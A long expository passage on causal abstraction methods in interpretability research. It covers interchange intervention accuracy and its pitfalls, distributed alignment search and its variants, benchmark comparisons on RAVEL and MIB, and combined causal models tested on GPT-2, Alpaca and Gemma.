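score = 𝕊 over *i* ~ *P* of Sim(τ(Solve(*L*ᵢ)), Solve(*H*_ω(*i*)))

Sim measures the similarity or distance between the two results, *P* is the probability distribution over interventions, and 𝕊 is a statistic, such as the mean or the maximum, that summarises these measurements.

The paper's example is a high-level model that rounds each number down to a multiple of ten and adds the results. For 27 + 35 it gives 20 + 30 = 50. The true sum is 62, which rounds down to 60, so the model is off by 10. It makes this error whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, and is exactly right otherwise. The average error is therefore 0.45 × 10 = 4.5, while the largest is 10 and the median is 0.

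The average and the worst case can also rank two hypotheses differently. Suppose a rival model adds in tens and then always adds 5 to the result. It is off by 5 every time, so its average error is slightly worse than the original model's (5 against 4.5), but its worst error is much smaller (5 against 10). Which model is better depends on what it is for. The original is better for getting as many answers exactly right as possible, since it is right for 55 of the 100 pairs of last digits, but only the rival keeps every answer within 6.

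The input distribution matters at least as much, because a score applies to a hypothesis and a set of interventions together. The original model is perfect if all the numbers in the test end in 0 to 4, since their last digits never add up to 10, but it is wrong every time if they all end in 5 to 9.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the percentage of swaps after which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction. In terms of the three choices, the similarity is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't, the distribution covers pairs of base and source inputs, and the statistic is the mean. If IIA is 100% over all pairs, the high-level model exactly describes what swaps do to the output. Geiger and colleagues write that,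 for scores below 100%, a higher score better justifies reasoning about the high-level model in place of the network.

Testing all pairs is rarely practical. Even inputs of just three numbers from 1 to 10 give 1,000 possibilities, and so a million ordered pairs. Researchers usually test a random sample, which estimates the average well but may miss rare failures. If a hypothesis fails on one swap in a thousand, a sample of 400 will contain no failures about two-thirds of the time.

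Suppose we test the hypothesis about the first two numbers with ten swaps on an imaginary network:

| Base | Source | Answer without the swap | Predicted answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 4, 9) | 6 | 11 | 11 |
| (2, 5, 1) | (3, 4, 8) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| (6, 1, 4) | (2, 2, 5) | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| (3, 3, 7) | (1, 5, 2) | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| (5, 4, 2) | (9, 8, 1) | 11 | 19 | 11 |
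| (8, 2, 6) | (7, 3, 4) | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| (2, 2, 9) | (5, 1, 3) | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| (7, 6, 5) | (10, 9, 2) | 18 | 24 | 18 |
| (4, 1, 8) | (2, 3, 6) | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| (1, 1, 5) | (8, 7, 3) | 7 | 20 | 15 |

The network gives the predicted answer in seven of the ten swaps, so the IIA is 70%. But in four of the ten, the first two numbers have the same sum in the base and the source, so the hypothesis predicts no change. A network whose answer didn't depend on the location at all would also get those four right and score 40%. On the six swaps that should change the answer, this network is right three times, or 50%. All three failures come from sources whose first two numbers add up to more than 10, a pattern the overall percentage doesn't show.

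The same problem affects a small example in the paper that introduced IIA. A network with two hidden neurons computes "A and B" correctly for all four combinations of true and false. The hypothesis is that one neuron stands for A and the other for B. There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs for each neuron, or 32 swaps, and 26 of them give the predicted output, so the IIA is 81.25%. But 24 of the 32 swaps shouldn't change the output, so a network whose output no swap affected would score 75%. The network is right on only four of the eight swaps that should change the output, and it never switches from false to true when it should.

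We can see why from the weights. When A and B are both true, the two neurons add up to 1.05, just above the threshold of 1 for answering "true". But each neuron gets 0.05 of its value from the other neuron's input. If either neuron comes from a run in which the other input was false, the total is 1.00 or less and the network answers "false". The network computes "A and B" perfectly, but not exactly as the hypothesis describes. The researchers then took one small training step that rewarded the network for giving the output the hypothesis predicts after a swap. This raised its IIA to 100% without changing any of its four ordinary answers.

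Some papers, such as *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024), avoid the problem by using only pairs of inputs for which the predicted output differs from the original one. But this misses failures in which a swap changes an output that should have stayed the same. Two of the six failures in the "A and B" network are of this kind, with the answer becoming "false" when it should have stayed "true". It is better to report the two groups of swaps separately, or to give the score that a network would get if no swap changed its output.

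The extreme case is swapping an input with itself. If this leaves the network unaffected, IIA on such swaps is just the network's ordinary accuracy on the task, as *Causal Abstraction* notes. Self-swaps are still useful for checking that the procedure works. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), a study of how models that process both images and text handle spatial facts, uses them this way. The model kept its original answer in all 128 self-swaps, although only 112 of those answers were correct, so the procedure itself was not disturbing the model. In 384 real swaps, the model never gave the answer the hypothesis predicted, although 13 answers did change, so the swaps had some effect.

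IIA also scores all wrong answers the same. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a language model had to give the largest of several numbers. In one example the numbers were 12 and 61, and the researchers replaced part of the activations at the first number with their values from when that number was 99. If that part held the number itself, the model should have answered 99, but it answered 12. The model seems to have picked the first number as the larger one and then reported the number that was actually written there. IIA counts this as a failure, just as if the model had answered 61, but the answer 12 suggests a better hypothesis, in which the part affects which number the model picks but not which digits it reports. The paper therefore also reports a separate score, position recovery.

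### Is this what it means to carry out a computation?

When researchers write that a network "adds the first two numbers", they seem to mean more than that a formula fits its behaviour. Philosophers have long asked what makes a physical system carry out one computation and not another. An early answer was that the system's states must map onto the computation's states, so that each step in one corresponds to a step in the other. In the 1980s and 1990s, Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that this condition is far too easy to satisfy, because with enough freedom in choosing the map, even a rock goes through the states of any computation.

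*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) proposes that a system carries out a computation when the computation, written as a causal model, is an abstraction of the system in the sense defined above. The argument starts from the view that explaining something causally means being able to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. We can't answer such questions with a map that matches only the states a system actually passes through, but an abstraction lets us answer all those that can be asked about the algorithm. It also shows how to control the system, because every change to a variable in the algorithm corresponds to some operation on the system.

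The proposal also lets researchers redescribe the system's variables before grouping them. This is necessary for trained networks because they tend to spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other variables. For example, one network learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Researchers couldn't match the obvious algorithm to any sets of its neurons, but could after rotating its activation space.

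The main difficulty is deciding how much redescription to allow. Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate it with two circuits for the task of comparing pairs. The first circuit checks whether the first two objects are alike, checks whether the last two are alike, and compares the results. The second also checks the first two, but it ignores the result and computes the final answer directly from all four objects. Nothing in the second circuit represents whether the last two objects are alike, but we can define a variable that is true whenever the unused check agrees with the final answer, which happens exactly when the last two are alike. With this variable, the first circuit's algorithm is an abstraction of the second circuit, but "setting" the check on the first two objects now means replacing the rule that produces the answer with a different rule that depends only on the last two.

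Many people would deny that the second circuit really carries out the first algorithm. The problem becomes general when there is no limit on redescription. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under mild conditions, any algorithm that gives the right answers is then an abstraction of any network that also gives them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) therefore treats a successful alignment as necessary but not sufficient for an interpretation to be right.

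Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this result and keep their definition. They think the second circuit does carry out the algorithm in a minimal sense, but that saying so explains little. A good explanation should also predict what a system will do with inputs nobody has tried. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by judging each pair and then comparing the judgements, the same method should work for arrows pointing up and down. A far-fetched redescription that fits only the shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. The reply is persuasive, but it means that matching an algorithm under intervention is only part of the evidence that a system carries it out, and performance on new inputs has to supply the rest.

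Suppose a network follows the pair-comparing algorithm, except that it treats one particular pair of different objects as the same. A more complicated algorithm that includes this exception would match the network exactly. The simple algorithm would match it only approximately, but it would let us describe the exception as a mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that simpler algorithms may also predict better. If so, the simple algorithm could be more useful for predicting how the network handles objects it has not yet seen, despite its lower IIA.

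## Finding the hypothesised variables inside the network

Before researchers can test a variable with swaps, they have to find the activations that stand for it. The residual stream of a mid-sized language model has about 4,000 numbers at every layer and token position, so nobody can try every group of them. The variable also may not correspond to any group.

### Why a variable seldom sits in one neuron

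Researchers who look for variables often call any single number in an activation vector a neuron, including the numbers in the residual stream. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how a network can contain a variable that has no neuron of its own. Their example computes "A and B" with two neurons. If true is 1 and false is 0, the neurons' values are:

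*h*₁ = 0.94*A* − 0.34*B*

*h*₂ = 0.34*A* + 0.94*B*

The network answers "true" when *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8. This happens only when A and B are both true, which gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88.

Suppose we think *h*₁ stands for A. We take a base in which only B is true and a source in which both are true, and copy *h*₁ from the source to the base. If we are right, the network should now answer "true", as it would if both were true. But the neurons add up to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network answers "false".

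The network contains *A* as a combination of the two neurons' values. Its weights rotate the pair (*A*, *B*) by 20°, and rotating the neurons' values back gives 0.94*h*₁ + 0.34*h*₂ = *A* and −0.34*h*₁ + 0.94*h*₂ = *B*. If we swap the value of the combination that equals *A*, the network outputs "true", as predicted.

Trained networks can have the same property. In the network that compares two pairs of objects, no group of neurons that Geiger and colleagues tried gave an IIA above 73% (chance is about 50%), while subspaces reached 100%. A transformer's residual stream is especially likely to mix variables, because each layer reads from and writes to it through matrices that can combine its numbers in any proportions.

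### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the right combinations by gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments that also trains neural networks. It works like this:

1. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions, *k*.
2. Make many pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, use the high-level model to work out the answer that the swap should produce.
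3. Start with a random rotation, a matrix that gives the activation vector new coordinates without losing any information. The first *k* coordinates will stand for the variable.
4. Run the network on both inputs and rotate both activation vectors. Replace the base's first *k* coordinates with the source's, and rotate the result back.
5. Let the network finish its computation from the altered vector. The loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the predicted answer. It is about 0.1 if *p* is 90% and 2.3 if *p* is 10%.
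6. Adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the loss, and repeat with other pairs.
7. Measure the IIA on pairs that played no part in the search.

The search changes only the rotation, leaving the network's weights and the high-level model fixed. It uses a loss instead of IIA because IIA only counts matching answers, so it doesn't register a small adjustment that makes the predicted answer slightly more likely.

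The fourth step has a compact formula. If *A* is the matrix made of the rotation's first *k* rows, the altered vector is

*h*′ = *h*(base) + *A*ᵀ*A* (*h*(source) − *h*(base))

Multiplying by *A*ᵀ*A* keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the chosen subspace. The formula needs only *k* rows of the rotation, so a program can learn those without learning the others.

### Choosing the layer, position and number of dimensions

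DAS doesn't determine where in the network to look, so researchers usually run it at many layers and a few likely token positions and compare the scores, which can differ widely. Geiger and colleagues also studied a version of BERT that judged whether one sentence follows from another, where the two sentences differed by a single word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. The high-level model had one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. With the largest subspaces they tried, the IIA was 67% at layer 7, 100% at layer 9 and 86% at layer 11.

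A subspace with too few dimensions may miss part of the variable, while one with too many will also carry other variables. A single dimension may be enough for a yes-or-no variable, and *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses one for each of its two binary variables.

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about what a subspace stores. In BERT, the subspace for "the first word implies the second" had an IIA of 100%. But when the researchers applied another rotation within it, they found that it split almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The subspace therefore stored the two words, from which the network could compute the relation later. The same check on the pair-comparing network gave 51%, about chance, so that network does seem to store whether two objects match and not just the objects.

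### Boundless DAS

A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions allows 4,096 values of *k*, and trying them all at every location would take far too long. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a version that learns the number of dimensions during the search.

After the rotation, the coordinates have an order, and each variable gets the stretch between two boundaries. Coordinates inside the stretch come from the source and the others from the base. Gradient descent can't move a sharp boundary, because shifting it from 100 to 100.3 changes nothing. Boundless DAS therefore blurs the boundaries and lets each coordinate mix the two inputs. The source's share of coordinate *i* is

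*M*ᵢ = sigmoid((*i* − *b*₁)/β) × sigmoid((*b*₂ − *i*)/β)

where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the boundaries, sigmoid is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β sets the amount of blur. With boundaries at 0 and 100 and β = 50, coordinate 50 takes 53% of its value from the source and coordinate 150 takes 26%. As β falls from 50 to 0.1 over the course of the search, these shares approach 100% and 0%. At the end, the program rounds every share to one or the other, which leaves an ordinary subspace.

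### The price-tagging experiment

Wu and colleagues tried their method on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that Stanford researchers made by training Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions. They had trouble finding a task with an intermediate step that open models of the time could do, and settled on one in which Alpaca had to say yes if a price lay within a given range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and no otherwise. Prices went from 0.00 to 9.99 dollars, and the ranges were between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars wide because Alpaca made too many errors on narrower or wider ones. Its accuracy was 85%.

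They compared four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly. The algorithms give different predictions for some swaps. In one example, the base has the range 2.50 to 7.50 and the price 1.50, and the source has the range 3.50 to 8.50 and the price 9.50. The right answer to both is no.

| Algorithm | Variable to swap | Predicted answer | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
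| Check the lower limit, and leave the rest to the final step | Is the price above the lower limit? | Yes | 90% | about 50% |
| Check both limits, then combine the results | Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper limit? | Yes for the lower limit, no for the upper | 86% | about 50% |
| Check whether the price is close enough to the middle of the range | The midpoint | No | 70% | about 60% |
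| Store the range as one item and compare the price with it at the end | The range | No | 72% | about 60% |

The source's price is above its lower limit, and the base's price is below its upper limit. If Alpaca checks the limits separately, copying the lower-limit result from the source into the base makes the base pass both checks. Alpaca should then output "yes", although the correct answer for each input alone is "no".

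The algorithms that check limits fit Alpaca much better than the other two. Their scores slightly exceed Alpaca's accuracy on the task, which is possible because a swap sometimes corrects an error. The algorithm that checks only the lower limit scored highest, but Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca uses both yes-or-no comparisons. The two hypotheses are compatible, since the one with a single comparison doesn't specify how Alpaca handles the upper limit. The hypothesis with two comparisons explains more but scores 4 points lower, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of aligning two variables at once.

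The search covered seven layers and every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. Scores were high around layer 10, one or two tokens after the price, then fell at the next few tokens and rose again at the last token in later layers. Alpaca therefore seems to make the comparisons soon after it processes the price and to copy the results to the position where it produces its answer. In successful searches, each variable took up 5–10% of the dimensions. This is 200 to 400 dimensions for one yes-or-no result, so the subspace may well contain other information too.

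The subspaces also worked on prompts that differed from those used to find them:

- The researchers searched with the range fixed at 5.49 to 8.49 dollars, then tested the lower-limit subspace with the range 2.51 to 5.51. The IIA was 94% on the old range and 95% on the new one, about the same as Alpaca's accuracy on each.
- They put irrelevant sentences before the instruction, such as "Koalas start each day with a long nap." The IIA for both comparisons was 83%, and Alpaca's accuracy was 84%.
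- They asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". The best IIA was again 83%, but scores fell in the last few layers at the final token, where the model is presumably turning the result into a particular word.

These results are good evidence that Alpaca uses the outcome of a comparison, but they don't explain how it makes the comparison. A swap inserts the outcome directly and bypasses the steps that normally produce it. The experiment doesn't show how Alpaca turns digits into a quantity, how it combines the price and the limit, or why it is wrong 15% of the time. On inputs that Alpaca got wrong, the best IIA was only 71%.

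We also can't be sure whether the subspace holds the outcome of the comparison or the two numbers that Alpaca still has to compare. The word-relation subspace in BERT had a perfect score but turned out to hold two words rather than their relation. Other algorithms might fit better, since the researchers tested only the four they had thought of.

### How DAS compares with probes, features and neurons

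Researchers can also choose what to swap without DAS. They can use the subspace that a probe reads, individual neurons, features from a sparse autoencoder, or principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. Two benchmarks compare these options.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can separate the attributes of one thing, such as a city's continent and language. Suppose a method has picked out a subspace for "continent". The researchers run the model on a sentence about Tokyo and copy the values in that subspace into its run on a prompt about Paris. If the prompt asks for the continent, the answer should change from Europe to Asia. If it asks what language people in Paris speak, the answer should still be French. The benchmark's score averages how often the chosen attribute changes as intended and how often the others are preserved.

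A swap that never changed an answer would score about 50%, because it would preserve the attributes that should stay the same but fail to change the one that should change. A swap that always replaced every attribute would also score about 50%.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which includes part of RAVEL and adds other tasks. One variable is the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object. If the right option is second in the base and fourth in the source, swapping in the source's value should make the model answer with the letter of the base's fourth option. Another variable is whether a one is carried in addition. The model has to carry a one for 17 + 25 but not for 30 + 47, so swapping the value from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32.

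The scores in the table are percentages. The RAVEL scores are for Llama 2 7B on wordings not used in the search, and the MIB scores are for the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

| What the researcher swaps | RAVEL | MIB: position of the right option | MIB: continent | MIB: carried one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace found by DAS | 57 | 91 | 83 | 65 |
| Subspace a probe reads | 51 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
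| Selected neurons | 50 | 73 | 80 | 58 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 47 | 65 | 72 | 55 |
| Selected principal components | 39 | 74 | 74 | 56 |
| The whole activation vector | 40 | 68 | 62 | 45 |

DAS scores highest in every column, but the comparison favours it because it builds its directions by optimising almost exactly what the benchmarks measure. The other methods select from directions found without using the high-level model or, in the probe's case, without using swaps. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat DAS's score as a ceiling against which to compare methods that have less guidance. DAS can also find only variables that someone has already hypothesised, whereas the features of a sparse autoencoder can reveal new ones.

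On RAVEL, the probe, the neurons and the autoencoder all scored close to the 50% that an ineffective swap would get. Autoencoders also reconstruct activations imperfectly, and the errors can alter answers that should stay the same. Huang and colleagues raised DAS's score from 57% to 66% by adding a second term to its loss, which penalises changes to the other attributes. The subspace used about 4% of the dimensions.

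Even then, some pairs of attributes were hard to separate. When the researchers changed a city's country, its language tended to change too, and latitude and longitude also tended to change together. All five methods that learned from labelled examples had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty comes from how the model stores these attributes. If so, a hypothesis that treats country and language as independent variables would be wrong about this model, however good the search for those variables.

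The poor results for autoencoder features may partly reflect the autoencoders available at the time. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports 72% for a sparse autoencoder on a different version of RAVEL and a different model, Gemma-2-2B, with 70% for changing the chosen attribute and 74% for preserving the others. Because of these differences, the result doesn't show that autoencoders have overtaken DAS. Autoencoder features are also only one way to decompose a network's activity, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026). Which features appear to carry a variable may therefore depend on the autoencoder as well as the network.

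Neither benchmark tests Cammarata's claim that most neurons are interpretable. That claim is about the neurons inside MLPs, whereas the benchmarks' neuron scores are for numbers selected from the residual stream.

### When the search finds nothing

No method found the carried 1 convincingly. The results for Gemma-2-2B were at chance, and Mueller and colleagues describe those for Llama as only "faint signs of success". The models may not carry a 1 at all, or they may represent it in a way that no flat subspace can capture.

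A more flexible search could find variables of that kind. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB in which one team improved substantially on the earlier scores with methods that included non-linear maps. But the more freedom a map has, the less a successful match proves. Even a linear search can find a high-scoring subspace by chance, so a good score needs further checks.

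Another problem is that DAS requires a complete high-level model before the search begins, because it needs a predicted answer for every swap. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that the search uses only those answers, not the rules that produce them. In their method, the researcher lists the answers that a variable can produce and states how a swap should change them, and the rest of the high-level model comes from the network.

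Suppose a question asks what colour coconuts are and labels its four options X, C, P and A, with brown second. The model gives C a probability of 70% and each other label 5%. Rescaled to add up to 100%, that is 82% for the second position and 6% for each of the others. These percentages become the target when the question is the source. After the swap, the model should divide its probability among the base's four labels in the same proportions, position by position, whatever those labels are.

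Given the same amount of data and training, the method performed about as well as DAS-style training on MIB, and it didn't need specially constructed pairs or correct answers. On science questions, its subspace tracked the model's own answers, including the wrong ones, better than a subspace trained on the correct answers did, which is useful for explaining a model that makes mistakes. However, the researcher no longer has to specify how the model computes the variable or what other variables it uses, so a successful search supports a claim about one variable, not about an algorithm.

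## Repairing a hypothesis that holds for only some inputs

Suppose a hypothesis correctly predicts the output for 70% of swaps. It may be right about most inputs, or it could be, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* puts it, "a completely misleading explanation" of the network. We can't tell which from the score alone, because it doesn't show which inputs led to the failures.

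Suppose we test two networks on every swap among 1,000 inputs. The first follows the hypothesis on 837 inputs and does something else on the rest, so every swap between two of the 837 succeeds and every other swap fails. Its IIA is 0.837², or 70%. In the second network, each swap has a 70% chance of succeeding, whatever the inputs, so its IIA is also about 70%. But the largest set of inputs within which every swap works in both directions contains 837 inputs for the first network and only about 15 for the second. We can repair the hypothesis for the first network just by adding a condition that says when it applies, but we probably need a different hypothesis for the second.

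### The largest set without exceptions

In an early study, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) tested BERT on an inference task with pairs of sentences that differ by a single word, such as "plants" and "flowers". They swapped activations at one location between every pair of their 2,678 examples, about 7 million swaps in total, and then searched for sets of examples in which every swap gave the answer the hypothesis predicted. The four largest sets they found had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If the swaps had affected the output at random, the expected number of sets with more than 20 examples would have been below 10⁻⁸, so chance does not explain these sets. But the largest covers less than 4% of the examples and only 13 of the 69 more specific words (such as "flowers") in the data.

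In 2021, Geiger and colleagues used the same idea to measure partial success on their harder logic task, which used sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". They treated 1,000 examples as points in a graph and joined two if swaps between them worked in both directions. The largest clique, meaning the largest set of points that are all joined to one another, is then the largest set of inputs on which the hypothesis holds without exception. For almost every variable in their high-level model, the network based on BERT had a sizeable clique, while the older type of network had much smaller ones. They drew conclusions only about the inputs inside the cliques.

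This measure is too strict in one way. Suppose a hypothesis is right about 99.9% of swaps among 100 inputs and the failures are random. The chance that all 9,900 swaps succeed is about 1 in 20,000. For every swap that fails, at least one of its two inputs must be left out of the set, and the method does not explain the inputs it leaves out.

The measure is also too lenient in one respect. Geiger and colleagues required each clique to contain at least one pair for which the swap should change the output. A clique of 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, so the correct result for nearly all of them could be no change. We would see the same result for those pairs if the location had no effect on the output.

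### Combined causal models

*Combining Causal Models* combines several high-level models into one. The models must have the same inputs and outputs but different intermediate variables. The researcher divides the possible inputs into groups that don't overlap and assigns a different model to each. The combined model contains all the intermediate variables, but for any given input, only the assigned model's variables are active. The others have an empty value.

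For the sum of three numbers, one such combination is:

| Inputs | Intermediate variable | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* is 3 or less | *P* = *x* + *y* | *P* + *z* | (2, 5, 4) gives 7, then 11 |
| *x* is 4 to 6 | *P* = *y* + *z* | *x* + *P* | (5, 2, 4) gives 6, then 11 |
| *x* is 7 or more | *P* = *x* + *y* + *z* | *P* | (8, 1, 2) gives 11 |

The last row shows the trivial model, whose only intermediate variable is the answer itself. It predicts that after a swap the network will give the source's answer. This prediction holds at any location that carries everything the network needs for its answer, so the trivial model is always faithful there, but it doesn't explain how the network adds.

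The strength of a combined model is the share of inputs assigned to models other than the trivial one. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness and zero strength. Assigning every input to "add the first two numbers first" gives full strength, but the faithfulness is then only whatever IIA that model has. Between these extremes, a researcher can set a minimum faithfulness, λ, and look for the strongest combination that meets it. The paper does this with a greedy algorithm:

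1. For each model, use distributed alignment search to find a subspace for its intermediate variable.
2. Run every swap between every two inputs. For each model, give each pair of inputs a weight of 1 if both swaps work, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does.
3. For each model, sort the inputs by how strongly they connect to the others. Add them to a set in that order for as long as the average weight within the set is at least λ.
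4. Assign the largest of these sets to its model, remove those inputs, and repeat with the remaining models.
5. Assign any inputs left over to the trivial model.

The paper's small illustration has eight inputs, two models and a λ of 0.4. Five of the inputs, which have an average weight of 0.45, go to one model. The other three go to the trivial model because no swap between them works under the second model, and the strength is 5/8.

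With λ = 1 and a single model, this is again a search for a clique. A lower λ allows some swaps to fail. But the algorithm can miss better divisions, and it ignores swaps between inputs in different groups. If it splits 1,000 inputs into two equal groups, it ignores half of all swaps. Those swaps would be a good test of whether the network treats the two groups differently.

Strength also measures only how many inputs a hypothesis covers, not how informative it is about them. A model in which the network has not yet added anything to *x* is as strong as one in which it has already computed *x* + *y*, if both cover the same number of inputs.

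### Adding three numbers in GPT-2 small

Once GPT-2 small could add the three numbers perfectly, the researchers searched each of its 12 layers for the variables of the different models. They used 256-dimensional subspaces spread over all the tokens of the prompt.

In layers 1 to 4, the researchers could find each of the three numbers separately with high IIA, so the network did not yet seem to have added any of them. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In the layers between, the scores changed gradually. Of the three possible partial sums, *x* + *y* scored highest, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so at the second number it has access to the first but not the third.

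The trivial model scored 100% at every layer, even the first. A subspace holding all three numbers would pass the same test, so the score doesn't show that the network had already added them by the first layer.

The researchers concluded from the intermediate scores that a layer represents different quantities for different inputs. At layer 7, with λ between 0.9 and 1, combining the model for *x* + *y* with the one for *x* or *y* alone covered more inputs than any of these models did separately. Combining all the models covered the most. At a λ of 0.8, the combinations had no advantage.

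The combinations' better results are unsurprising, because the algorithm starts with the largest set of inputs that any single model covers and only adds to it. The intermediate scores could also have arisen if layer 7 held a half-finished sum for every input. Swaps could then succeed only some of the time, even though the network processed all inputs the same way.

### Boolean logic, and groups that can't fail

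The second experiment used formulas such as "not (not X and Y)". Each has two truth values, "and" or "or" between them, and three places where a "not" may appear, which makes 64 possible inputs. GPT-2 small again learned to answer all of them correctly. It could work from the inside out, first computing X′, the value of X after applying any "not" directly in front of it. Or it could use De Morgan's laws to move the outer "not" inside, turning the example into "X or not Y".

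In one set of comparisons at layer 10, no single model covered more than 50% of the inputs at full faithfulness, but combining the model for X′ with the one for X covered 75%. Combining the model for the "not" in front of X with the model for X after both the inner and outer "not" covered 88%, although each covered less than 50% alone. At a λ of 0.8, every model, single or combined, covered all the inputs.

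However, a network whose output never changed under any swap could also reach 50% and 75%. In half of the 64 inputs, the other side of the formula settles the answer. For example, "X′ and false" is false whatever X′ is. No swap of X′ among these 32 inputs should change the output, so the model for X′ would be perfectly faithful on this 50% of inputs. Among the other 32, X is true in 16, and swapping X between those 16 shouldn't change the output either. Adding those 16 to the first 32 gives 48 of 64 inputs, or 75%.

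So the 75% is not evidence that GPT-2 uses either variable. The 88% is better evidence, because the same reasoning gives that pair of models at most 75%. Full coverage at a λ of 0.8 is also weak evidence, since a network that ignored the swaps would score about 75% on all pairs for these variables. The arithmetic task is a much harder test, because swapping *x* + *y* should leave the answer unchanged only if both inputs have the same *x* + *y*, and at most 100 of the 1,000 inputs have any given sum.

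### When the repair is a missing variable

A hypothesis can succeed on a large group of inputs even though it misdescribes the network on all of them. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, GPT-2 small learned to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C were each true half the time. At one location, the researchers found a direction that seemed to represent the final answer, with an IIA of about 78%. They built a graph joining pairs of inputs whose swaps succeeded, then searched it for sets in which at least 98% of pairs were joined. The inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether "A and B" was true.

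When "A and B" is false, the answer is C, and a further search found C at that location. This explains the score well. If the direction holds C, swapping it gives an unexpected output only when C is false in the source and "A and B" differs between the two inputs. The chance of that is 1/2 × 3/8, or about 19%, so the IIA should be about 81%.

Saying that the location always stores C is simpler than using a combined causal model, which could have described this network as storing the answer for some inputs and not for others. The researchers therefore added "A and B" to the high-level model as a new variable and found it at another location. They then separated A from B by examining an earlier, weaker match for that variable in the same way.

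### Testing the division on new inputs

If a researcher can assign each input to whichever model fits it best, some of the fit will come from that freedom, just as it does with an unrestricted alignment map. In the GPT-2 experiments, the same swaps determined both the groups and the scores. The algorithm also produced a list of inputs rather than a rule, so its output can't be used to choose a model for an input that isn't on the list.

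To guard against this, a researcher can find a rule for the groups using some inputs, then run swaps on other inputs without changing the rule. *Bucketing the Good Apples* did this with Gemma-2-2B. Each prompt contained ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?" The hypothesis was that the model works out the position of the relevant statement and retrieves the name from there. Swaps worked in both directions for only 24% of pairs, and most successes involved the first three statements or the last.

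The researchers turned this into a rule that the hypothesis holds for statements 1, 2, 3 and 10. On new prompts that met the rule, the IIA was 90%. Selecting prompts with a classifier that used sparse autoencoder features raised it to 98%. If the four positions are equally common, a network that ignored the swaps would score only about 25%, because most swaps between positions should change the answer.

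A division can also generalise without the hypothesis being right. The same paper tested a subspace for the language spoken in a city, which had an IIA of only 14.3% on new examples. IIA was about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within another of Spanish-speaking ones, and a classifier could assign new cities to the right group 90% of the time. But swapping the language of one city for that of another in the same group shouldn't change anything, so the high scores don't show that the subspace controls the language.

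A test on new inputs also needs enough swaps. Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that picking the best result after testing many makes its score too optimistic. By the paper's formula, 738 random swaps are enough to estimate the IIA of one hypothesis, fixed in advance, to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. A researcher choosing among 20 hypotheses would need 1,337 swaps for each to keep the same margin and overall confidence.

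Larger samples don't help if the swaps are of the wrong kind. Asiaee compared a classifier of handwritten digits with a simplified version that kept half of the units in one layer. The two agreed 99% of the time when each of those units had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% when the chance was 50%.

### Mixing mechanisms instead of dividing inputs

The rule about statements 1, 2, 3 and 10 says where the hypothesis about position fails, but not what the model does instead. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, had already proposed an answer, based on swaps in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Suppose the base input is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The source is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" Swapping the activations at the last token, just before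 the model retrieves its answer, separates three possible mechanisms:

- If the activations hold a position, the model should answer "jam", from the second statement.
- If they hold the name in the question, it should answer "ale", which is what Ann loves in the base.
- If they hold a pointer to the word "pie", it should answer "pie".

With 20 statements, position almost fully determined the answer near the ends of the list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. There, the model's answers often came from a statement near the right position or followed one of the other two mechanisms.

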